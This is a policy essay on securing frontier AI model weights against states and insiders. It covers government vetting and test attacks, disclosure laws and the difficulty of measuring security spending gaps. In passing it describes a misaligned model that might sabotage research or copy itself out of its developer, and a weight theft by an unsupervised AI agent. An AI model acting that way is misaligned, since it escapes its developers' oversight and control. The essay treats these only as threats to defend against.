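Companies can do their own vetting, but employment law limits it. California forbids them to ask about criminal history on an initial job application. Federal law bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests, which some intelligence agencies use routinely. An employer generally can't reject a recent permanent resident or a refugee for lacking citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it to. Nevo suggests that sensitive AI jobs may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

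In late 2026, developers' employees could get security clearances to work on classified contracts, as any other contractor's employees could. No publicly known programme cleared researchers simply because they handled the weights of a commercial model. Anthropic asked for faster clearances for the AI industry in 2025, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) had a substantial backlog at the time.

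### Surveillance and arrest

A company can search its own offices, monitor its own computers and dismiss an employee it distrusts, but it can't tap that employee's home telephone or demand their bank records. The FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States, can do both with the necessary legal approval. These powers matter most against bribery and extortion, because much of the evidence for them lies outside the company.

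Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir. A company that finds a bug can remove it and look for more, but it would probably need the FBI's help to use telephone or bank records to trace whoever planted it. Only prosecutors can bring federal criminal charges.

Any company can report a suspected spy to the FBI for free, but the FBI decides how much effort to put into the case. Companies also don't always report what they find. OpenAI, for example, did not report the 2023 breach of its forum. Nevo wants clear procedures for employees who notice suspicious activity or receive threats. Mitch and colleagues suggest reviewing how threats to AI developers rank among the priorities that guide US intelligence collection.

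### Test attacks by the NSA

Nevo proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA run quarterly exercises in which they attack strategically important AI systems. They would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and test what a disloyal employee could do with valid credentials. The developer would then have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

Government testers have some advantages over commercial ones. Mitch and colleagues point out that some government teams can use classified reports to copy a particular state's methods, and that government testers have experience with isolated networks. Their tests can also run longer. A CISA team spent eight months testing one federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two to three months.

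A developer can buy part of what it needs to simulate an attack by a state. RAND puts the market price of a zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so 50 would cost between $500,000 and $125 million. A rich developer could afford that and an eight-month test. But it can only authorise attacks on its own systems. A foreign intelligence service might go through the developer's telephone company, its cloud provider or equipment being shipped from the factory, and hired testers would need each owner's permission to do the same.

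The NSA became much more involved with frontier AI in 2026, but the public evidence is mostly about testing models. In June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Taft, another law firm, notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

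A security executive told CPO Magazine that CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI before the order. In August the NSA wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the new programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The programme may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He calls the NSA the only federal agency that can test the top models in this way. He also reports that intelligence officials worry China could steal the companies' work on breaking encryption, and notes that the companies are still responsible for their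 own security.

Testing a model can show what an attacker could do with it, but not whether an attacker could steal it. The NSA is not publicly known to have carried out a test attack on a frontier developer's own network. It may have done so in secret, since Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were already working on undisclosed safety measures in August.

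The NSA offers free security testing to defence contractors, which may include developers with military contracts, and CISA offers it to private organisations more widely. Staffing limits how much testing they can do. Mitch and colleagues describe chronic shortages on the government's teams, and CISA's team shrank in early 2025. Developers may also be reluctant to let government hackers into their networks, because of customers' privacy or because the results could lead to more regulation. As a first step, Mitch and colleagues suggest joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the government team work.

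### Accredited buildings

Government officials must approve a building's construction, alarms and access rules before it can hold classified information. A company can't apply for this approval just because it wants a more secure building. It needs a reason to handle classified information and sponsorship from a government agency or an approved contractor. The weights of a commercial model are not ordinarily classified, so storing them is not a sufficient reason.

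A company can still copy the building rules, as it would under the draft SL5 Standard, but it would have to certify the result itself, without outside inspection, and would not have permission to bring in classified warnings.

Anthropic has indirect access to accredited facilities through Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, but their accreditation doesn't cover the ordinary data centres where it trains its models and serves most of its customers. Nevo thinks a data centre secure enough for SL5 is unlikely to exist without government support. Under his proposal, the government would own the sites and companies would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

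### Deterrence

A state that is considering a theft can weigh what it might gain against what it might lose. In a simple model, it attacks if:

**p × V > c + q × D**

Here p is the chance of success, V is the model's value to the state, and c is the cost of the operation. q is the chance that the victim's government identifies the state and responds, and D is the damage the response would do.

Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to the state and the operation costs $1 billion. If the state fears no response, the developer has to push the attack's chance of success below 10 per cent to make it a bad bet. If the state expects a 20 per cent chance of a response that would cost it $10 billion, its expected cost rises to $3 billion, and the developer only has to keep the attack's chance of success below 30 per cent.

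A developer can make attacks harder and less likely to succeed by improving its defences, and it can help investigators by keeping good records. But punishing the attacking state depends almost entirely on governments, which can impose sanctions, expel diplomats, charge the hackers or retaliate in kind. The punishment may be mild in practice, because almost every powerful state spies and few expect to be punished severely for it.

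Deterrence, if it works, reduces the number of attacks and may lower the security level a company needs. It doesn't raise the level the company has achieved, because RAND defines the levels by the attacks that defences would stop. The September warning showed that US agencies were willing to attribute distillation publicly, but being named in a warning is a mild penalty. No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model, so there is no precedent for how the United States would respond.

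### What money buys slowly

Secure hardware, trusted chips and experienced staff are available to private buyers in principle, but a developer that needs them next year may not get them.

Confidential computing is one example. Mitch and colleagues reported in 2025 that chipmakers were building it into new AI chips, but nobody had used it at the scale needed to train and run frontier models. The largest data centres were on course to contain millions of chips. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the Defense Department or a large cloud company build early versions of the secure devices RAND wants for SL5.

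Part of the hardware problem may also require government help. Nevo notes that the US government has held back some of its anti-tampering technology because it is sensitive. A developer could pay engineers to reinvent it, but they wouldn't know how close they were to the government's version.

A developer can inspect the chips it receives but has little power to make its suppliers' suppliers disclose where their parts come from. Nevo wants the Commerce Department to map the supply chain from factory to data centre, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with the goods. He also suggests a list of trusted suppliers and a national reserve of critical AI components, similar to the US oil reserve.

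People who have defended networks against states are also scarce, and the government is trying to hire them too. Its Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had taken on 10 people by late May 2026, according to Defense One (2026). A developer can outbid the government for an experienced tester, but if it hires one from the NSA or CISA, the government can test fewer companies.

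### How much of SL4 a company can reach alone

RAND's overview lists 41 measures that SL4 adds to SL3. Judging by their descriptions, none requires government permission. One is compliance with FedRAMP High, whose controls a company can apply without official authorisation. Six others depend on specialised or audited hardware, such as confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data. A company could start on the remaining 34 with its own money and staff.

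This count somewhat overstates how sufficient private effort is. The measures differ greatly in importance, and RAND deliberately considered only what AI companies could do themselves, so its list excludes FBI surveillance and sanctions, however useful they might be.

Other evidence suggests that private companies can do a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired former intelligence officers who know how foreign services recruit and deceive people. These officers can't lawfully share the secrets they learned in government, and their knowledge will become dated, but much of it should remain useful for years. Companies can also buy threat intelligence from commercial firms, some of which track state hackers across many clients.

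Attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, in an operation that RAND cites. Kaspersky discovered the operation by monitoring its own network, but only after the attackers had been active for years. A company with excellent staff can sometimes catch a state-level attacker without government help, though perhaps not before it has lost something valuable.

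Private effort could probably complete most of the SL4 benchmark, given enough time for the hardware. It is less certain that completing it would stop most standard state operations, which is what SL4 means. Hired testers can find many of the weaknesses a state would use, but without government help a developer would know less about which methods states currently use and whether its defences stop them.

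RAND adds 17 more measures at SL5, where companies sooner reach the limit of what they can do on their own. One of these measures is protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence. A company can build secure facilities and write the rules for them, but it can't reproduce the government's background checks.

### Where the price runs out

The spending gap is C(L) − S, where S is the developer's security spending and C(L) is the yearly cost of the cheapest set of measures that would reach level L. If no set of measures available to a private company can reach level L, C(L) has no value and the spending gap is undefined. The protection gap still has a value, because it depends only on the required and achieved levels.

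On current evidence, C(L) has a private price in principle at the SL4 benchmark, although nobody has published one. It probably has no private price at SL5 without government help. The earlier estimate of $0.5 billion to $3.4 billion a year for the hypothetical Company C therefore covers only the part of SL5 that a company can buy.

Suppose Company C spends the full $3.4 billion but gets no government help, and reviewers place it at SL4. It has no spending gap relative to the estimate, but it still has a protection gap of one level. Spending another $1 billion on the same things might not close that gap.

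Companies can buy some government help indirectly by taking on classified work, which can get a developer a sponsor for its building and clearances for some of its staff. Mitch and colleagues outline a programme in which developers whose models handle Secret or Top Secret data for the government would need the equivalent of SL5. Developers would then have to pay to meet the contract's conditions in order to get the help. But the government would still decide whom to sponsor, and contracts for classified work would not necessarily cover a developer's commercial models.

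An analyst can deal with this by stating the government help that an estimate assumes:

**C(L | G) = the company's yearly cost of reaching level L, given government help G**

If government help G includes security clearances, intelligence and regular NSA tests, the cost C(5 | G) may be finite. If the government also pays for the data centre, that cost may be much smaller. Free help doesn't count towards S, the company's security spending, so the company's protection can improve while S stays the same.

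The spending gap also depends on the deadline. If secure chips will take four years to arrive, a company can't buy SL5 within one year at any price, even if the government gives it everything else. Two analysts who agree on every private cost could therefore publish very different gaps for the same developer if one assumes NSA tests and a 2030 deadline and the other assumes no government help and a deadline next year.

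## What disclosure laws and codes reveal

No law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to publish its security budget, security headcount or an assessed security level. Legislators wrote most of the existing rules to reveal dangerous capabilities and accidents, and security is one item among many. How much outsiders can learn from each rule depends on who must report, to whom and how soon, what the company may redact, and whether anyone checks.

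### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

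That item doesn't mention algorithmic insights, and the law sets no minimum standard. A company only has to describe how it "approaches" the subject, so one developer at SL2 and another at SL4 could both comply with a few general paragraphs. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law. The framework covers how the company protects its weights and responds to safety incidents, but outsiders still don't know how much Anthropic spends on either.

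SB 53 makes a company's published statements somewhat more reliable. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the company's framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Failing to follow the framework is also a violation. An awkward side effect is that specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A developer that promised SL4 and missed it could face a penalty, while one that promised "appropriate" security probably would not.

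The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue over its latest 12 months was about $35 billion, so it takes in $1 million roughly every 15 minutes. A company of that size probably worries more about bad publicity than about the fine.

Nobody routinely checks whether companies comply with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an American advocacy group, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The final law omits an earlier draft's requirement for annual third-party audits. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, those audits would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

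Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require them to send the full text to the state.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that definition, a developer doesn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service has copied a model and is using it, so long as nobody is hurt or killed as a result.

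Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include the loss of more than $1 billion of property. The loss must result from something a frontier model did, such as a theft it committed without meaningful human supervision, so a billion-dollar theft by human spies would not count. A theft of weights by an unsupervised AI agent might count, although the law excludes falls in a company's share price from the loss.

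SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include weight theft that causes only property damage or loss. The provisions protect employees responsible for handling the risk of such incidents, so the broader definition probably brings in more of the people who guard the weights. It doesn't oblige the company to report a theft that causes only property damage or loss. Protected employees can report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or created a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

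From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. If a report counts no thefts of model weights, it will mean only that no developer reported one that led to an injury. The state must also review each year how the law defines the models and developers it applies to, but this review doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

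California still has some room to make the law more effective. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), implementing it still involves deciding how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The paper also says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to publish anything under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53, including its narrow definition of weight theft. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for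 repeat violations.

An earlier version of the act, also from the New York State Senate, would have covered more thefts. It included theft of the weights or unauthorised access to them if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

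But the final act could be more informative than California's law for two reasons. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, including the security of unreleased weights. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use that power to ask for an assessed security level or a staff count without new legislation, though a developer might challenge such a request in court.

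Illinois has gone further by requiring an annual independent audit. The state's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the developer can require this to happen on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

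The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, but not whether that framework is good enough. If a company promises only to stop criminal groups, readers could learn nothing from a clean audit about its defences against states. The auditor must assess internal controls in detail, but the public gets a summary and a redacted report, and the state's officials also receive a redacted copy.

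### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

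Of all these rules, the code comes closest to producing a protection level. Each signatory must define a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects. Anthropic has told investors that states want its weights, so it would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect state attackers. The code also covers physical security and protection against theft over a model's whole life, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that a company that can't rule out a serious risk by simpler means will often have to adopt at least the state of the art.

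Most of this information goes to the Commission's AI Office, not the public. The office can see a signatory's unredacted framework and gets a report on each model. The public gets summaries of both only "as necessary", according to a sample framework by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025). Even the full framework needs only a "high-level description" of a company's measures, according to a later version from METR.

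xAI's Risk Management Framework, which appeared in August 2025, is probably the clearest public example of the kind of goal the code calls for, because it names a motivated non-state actor as the attacker to stop. It doesn't show whether xAI has met that goal or what it spent on it.

A signatory has to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights, to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it, even if nobody is injured. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $35 billion, the maximum fine is about $1.05 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

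### US securities rules

The SEC's rules exist to inform investors, so reports made under them are public. Since December 2023, a listed company has had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The report covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but a company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US attorney general can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

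Microsoft used this route in January 2024, when it reported that hackers associated with a state had accessed the email accounts of some senior leaders and of staff in its security and legal departments. In March it added that the hackers had used what they found to access, or try to access, some of its source code and internal systems. Few other official disclosures give as much detail about a state's attack on a frontier developer. Microsoft made the January disclosure before it had decided whether the incident was likely to affect its finances materially, so a company less willing to disclose might have waited.

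A theft of weights could be material to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose businesses depend on a few models. Managers at Alphabet or Microsoft could more easily argue that one stolen model would hardly affect the group's results. The disclosure rules apply to Anthropic once its registration statement takes effect, and do not yet apply to OpenAI. Listed companies' annual reports do not give security budgets or staff numbers.

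| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Budget | Headcount | Protection level | Incident count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | No | Only if the company states one | Anonymised yearly total for a narrow class, from January 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | No | No | Only if the company states one | Anonymised yearly total for a narrow class, from January 2028 |
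| Illinois act | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | No | No | Only if the company states one, but an auditor checks compliance | Anonymised yearly total for a narrow class, first due by January 2029 |
| EU code | In force for signatories | No | No | The attackers each company aims to stop, mainly for the AI Office | Individual reports to the AI Office |
| SEC rules | In force for listed companies | No | No | No | Public reports of material incidents |

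### How a quiet theft would be reported

Suppose in March 2027 a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the best model at Company E, a fictional developer listed in New York that has signed the EU code. Company E notices in April. Nobody has been hurt, and the model still works.

| Rule | Must Company E report the theft? | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois act | No, unless it leads to death or injury | Nobody |
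| EU code | Yes, within five days | The AI Office |
| SEC rules | Only if the theft is material | The public, possibly after a delay |

The state laws would cover the theft if somebody later used the stolen model to hurt people and Company E found out. But a government that wants the model for its own research has no reason to use it in a way that would expose the theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that reporting deadlines vary widely between these regimes, but for this kind of theft the deadline matters much less than the definition of an incident.

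A regulator could therefore know about a theft that the public never hears of. Even a duty to publish every detected theft would leave undetected ones hidden. The earlier assumptions were a 30 per cent probability of a theft, a 40 per cent chance that the developer notices it and a 30 per cent chance that the public then hears of it. Under those assumptions, the absence of public reports lowers the probability that a theft has occurred to about 27 per cent. If developers had to publish every theft they noticed, the absence of reports would lower it to about 20 per cent (0.3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.88).

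### Subpoenas and court cases

Authorities can also demand information that routine rules don't cover. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

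The FTC can examine whether a company deceived customers about its security, and it could subpoena budgets and staff lists if they were relevant. There is no public sign that it has done so. Companies' answers to such subpoenas are normally confidential, so the public would probably learn of them only through a complaint, a settlement or a leak. Investigations also cover only the companies and dates the agency chooses, so they are a poor way to compare developers or track one over time.

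Criminal cases can reveal more about a single failure. In its 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, the US Justice Department described how he copied material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account. The indictment is unusually precise public evidence of how one employee got past a developer's controls, but it covers events in 2022 and 2023 and exists only because Google and the FBI caught him.

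### Proposals to go further

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), addressed mainly to the US federal government, proposes broader rules. Developers would have to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights to a government agency within 15 days, even if it harmed nobody. This would close the largest gap in the state laws, but only for thefts that developers detect. It would not cover an intruder who accessed the weights without copying or maliciously altering them.

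Anthropic wants developers to publish a broad description of their security programme and give the agency detailed documents on request. They would regularly test their defences against outsiders and insiders, including their protection of "algorithmic secrets". They would tell the agency which categories of weakness they found and how much progress they had made in fixing them. Anthropic also wants penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue.

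The agency could estimate a developer's security level from such material, but the public could not, because incident reports would be exempt from public-records laws and the published description could stay general. Independent evaluators would review each company's risk report and say whether its redactions were appropriate, which would help readers judge how much to trust it. But the proposal would not require developers to meet a particular security level or disclose their budgets or staff numbers. Parts of it, such as a public risk report every six months, resemble Anthropic's existing practice, so it would probably require less change at Anthropic than at some of its rivals.

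Mitch and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that each depends on four things: a capable lead body, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. If one of these is weak, companies comply less. SB 53 has a lead body and some enforcement, but no security standard and no routine verification. From these cases Mitch and colleagues derived three possible regimes for AI:

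- **Government standards.** Congress would make security standards compulsory for high-risk developers, with goals for protection against states. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect sites, and government teams would test the defences. It could suspend a company's operations and publicise its failures.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers that want to sell to the US government would have to pass an outside assessment at one of three tiers, and could lose their authorisation.
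- **Industry certification.** A consortium of companies would set common standards, have outside auditors check its members and list those that pass in a public register.

A fourth option leaves companies to regulate themselves, with more government help. Mitch and colleagues expect compulsory standards to give the most security and impose the heaviest burden, and self-regulation to give the least security and impose the lightest burden. The ranking is different if the aim is to let outsiders measure the protection gap. Industry certification would probably have looser standards, but its public register would show which companies had met them. A strict government inspector might know far more but publish only the failures. Lawmakers could combine strict inspection with public disclosure by requiring publication of the security level that each inspection confirms.

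Federal law could also reduce the information available. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Whether outsiders would learn more under the draft depends on what the auditors would check and how much of their findings would be public.

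### The case for secrecy

California's legislature said it kept incident reports out of the public record because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Some details would plainly help an attacker, such as the exact limit on outgoing data, which suppliers a company trusts, or which control has an exception. A foreign service could also combine disclosures that may each be harmless, such as a headcount, a set of job advertisements and an audit summary, to find out which team is short of people.

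Publishing a developer's security level could also help attackers choose a target. If one developer were at SL2 and its rivals at SL4, criminals would go after the weaker one. Sending detailed reports to regulators gives attackers another place to steal them from. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, which had collected them for background checks intended partly to protect secrets.

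These objections apply much more to descriptions of defences than to summary measures. RAND's SL3 benchmark contains many separate requirements, so an attacker who learns that a company has fallen just short of it doesn't learn which ones are missing. An auditor's opinion that a company meets its stated goal reveals even less. A capable state can also investigate through spies, former employees and trial attacks, so it would learn less from a public rating than investors or legislators would. Anthropic has already said publicly that a state could get past its defences, which is more useful to an attacker than most summary figures would be.

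Disclosing a spending band is safer still. Companies could be required to say only whether they spend $100–200 million, $200–400 million, $400–800 million or $800 million–$1.6 billion a year on security. This would cut the uncertainty about Anthropic's budget from a factor of nearly seven to a factor of two, and a hacker could do almost nothing with the band. JPMorgan Chase published its security budget and the number of people involved for 2018, and there is no public sign that this helped anyone break in.

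The worry that disclosure helps attackers choose targets is harder to answer, because even a published security level with no details could help them. This matters most for criminals, who can pick the easiest victim, whereas a state that wants the best model will go after the company that has it. Regulators could delay publishing levels by six months to give weak companies time to improve, or first publish only the number of companies at each level. They could reduce the risk to their own files by reading sensitive documents at the developer's offices, as the Illinois law lets developers require auditors to do.

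Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious about disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), written by a law firm for its clients, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Outsiders should therefore be sceptical when a company cites security to justify withholding a summary figure that would also expose it to liability.

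Any published measure can also distort companies' behaviour. A company could move into a higher spending band by relabelling ordinary IT work as security, or concentrate on the items an auditor checks. Common definitions would limit relabelling, and unannounced test attacks would discourage companies from concentrating on audited items. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency should come first because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A few summary measures fit that approach because they leave companies free to choose their own defences.

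### Disclosures that would make the gap measurable

A developer could report the following items once a year without describing any particular defence:

- the security level it thinks its most capable model needs, and by when
- the level it has reached, separately for weights and for algorithmic insights, with the date, the name of the assessor and the access the assessor had
- its yearly security spending, in a band, under a common definition that includes its share of protection paid for by a parent group or a cloud provider
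- the number of full-time security staff, including contractors
- its own estimate of the yearly cost of the level it needs, in a band, and the government help that the estimate assumes
- the number of confirmed cases of unauthorised access to weights or important insights, including those that hurt nobody

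## Why the gap resists measurement from outside

The spending gap is the yearly cost of a security level minus what the developer already spends. For the hypothetical Company C, moving from SL3 to SL5 costs between $503 million and $3.38 billion a year. Estimates of Anthropic's security spending run from $241 million to $1.63 billion. The gap is smallest if the cost is at its lowest and spending at its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

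**range of the spending gap = [C_low − S_high, C_high − S_low]**

- Lowest: $0.50 billion − $1.63 billion = −$1.13 billion
- Highest: $3.38 billion − $0.24 billion = $3.14 billion

The range for the gap is $4.27 billion wide and includes zero, so an outsider can't tell from these figures alone whether Anthropic spends $3 billion a year less than SL5 would cost or $1 billion more.

Subtracting Anthropic's total security spending from Company C's cost makes a negative gap look more plausible than it is. Company C's cost covers only the extra measures beyond SL3, whereas Anthropic's spending covers all its security, and most of that spending presumably keeps the company at or near SL3. If *S* is Anthropic's present spending and *a* is the share of it that already pays for the extra measures, the gap is the extra cost minus *a* × *S*.

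| Share of present spending that already pays for the extra measures (*a*) | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$1.13 billion | $3.14 billion |
| 50% | −$0.31 billion | $3.26 billion |
| 0% | $0.50 billion | $3.38 billion |

The gap is positive throughout if *a* is below about 31 per cent (503 ÷ 1,630). Anthropic's true share is probably lower, since its work on isolated environments is still at an early stage, but the company has not published the split. A spending gap is therefore likely, but it could be almost any size up to a few billion dollars.

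Uncertainty about lost research speed accounts for $1.88 billion, or 44 per cent, of the width of the range in the first row. Uncertainty about present spending accounts for 33 per cent, and uncertainty about all other costs for 23 per cent. If Anthropic announced that it spends exactly $600 million a year on security, the range would still run from −$0.1 billion to $2.8 billion. If it instead published a measured research slowdown of 15 per cent, the range would narrow to between −$0.5 billion and $1.9 billion.

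Other reasonable inputs give results outside these ranges, which are not confidence intervals. If Anthropic had $10 billion a year of research to isolate instead of Company C's $5 billion, the highest estimate of the gap would rise to about $5.3 billion. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guesses that SL5 takes a third of a company's budget, which would put the gap at $9.4 billion to $10.8 billion.

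The cost also depends on what the company wants to do at the secure site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. RAND thinks a company could build one today with proven technology, if its users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. No research would happen there, which removes the largest item in Company C's estimate and lowers the total to between $0.24 billion and $1.24 billion a year. But the facility would not protect a model during training, so two analysts who both price "SL5" may be pricing very different facilities.

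### Costs that belong to several budgets

Better disclosure would narrow the range for S, but some security costs have no single correct value. Epoch AI estimates that owning an AI data centre costs about $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for a 1,000-megawatt site. If 2 per cent of that pays for guards, locks and secure hardware, it comes to $170 million a year, which is 70 per cent of the lowest estimate of Anthropic's entire security budget. This spending would appear in the accounts as infrastructure.

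Anthropic rents much of its computing, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its cloud providers may not know how much they spend on protecting Anthropic. The same guards and engineers protect every customer at a site, and Anthropic's share of their cost could differ depending on whether a provider divided it by floor space, electricity or revenue.

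Security also overlaps with AI safety. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against a misaligned model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, are largely the same as those against states. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on a system that watches both its AI agents and its employees. It could count all of that as security spending, or half, or only the $10 million it would save if it stopped watching the employees. Each choice is defensible, so S would depend partly on convention even if the developer's accounts were honest and detailed.

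### Why the same money buys different protection

A developer's total spending also doesn't show how well it has chosen what to protect. An attacker who can choose between several routes will take the easiest, so the chance of a theft depends on the weakest route:

**p = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)**

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success on each of eight routes and a 60 per cent chance on a ninth. If a company spends $100 million to halve the risk on the first eight, the attacker's best chance stays at 60 per cent. If it instead spends $5 million to reduce the risk on the ninth to 10 per cent, the attacker's best chance falls to 10 per cent.

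Real breaches often follow this pattern. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia. It got in by deceiving people and needed no zero-days.

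*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, describes a similar failure at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic released it to a limited set of organisations. The incident shows how one contractor's access can defeat an expensive effort to restrict a model, although reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

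*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites a common explanation that defence is hard because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to stop every attack. This is true when there are separate routes in, but an attacker on any one route has to get through every independent layer of defence along it. An extra $100 million can therefore buy a great deal of protection or none, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing how the defences fit together.

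### Missing evidence about attackers

Even a full plan of the defences would not show whether they can stop a state, because states hide their best methods. A state may spend millions of dollars finding a zero-day, and each time it uses the flaw, the victim may notice and the software's maker may then fix it. States therefore have good reason to use cheaper methods wherever those will work, so the attacks that defenders know about probably include too few of the most advanced ones.

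Many other attacks never become known. Ladish says most targets in leaked records from the US National Security Agency do not appear in public reports of breaches.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, also concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who carried it out. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. An analyst can therefore no longer safely attribute an advanced intrusion to OC4, and a crude one may still come from a state.

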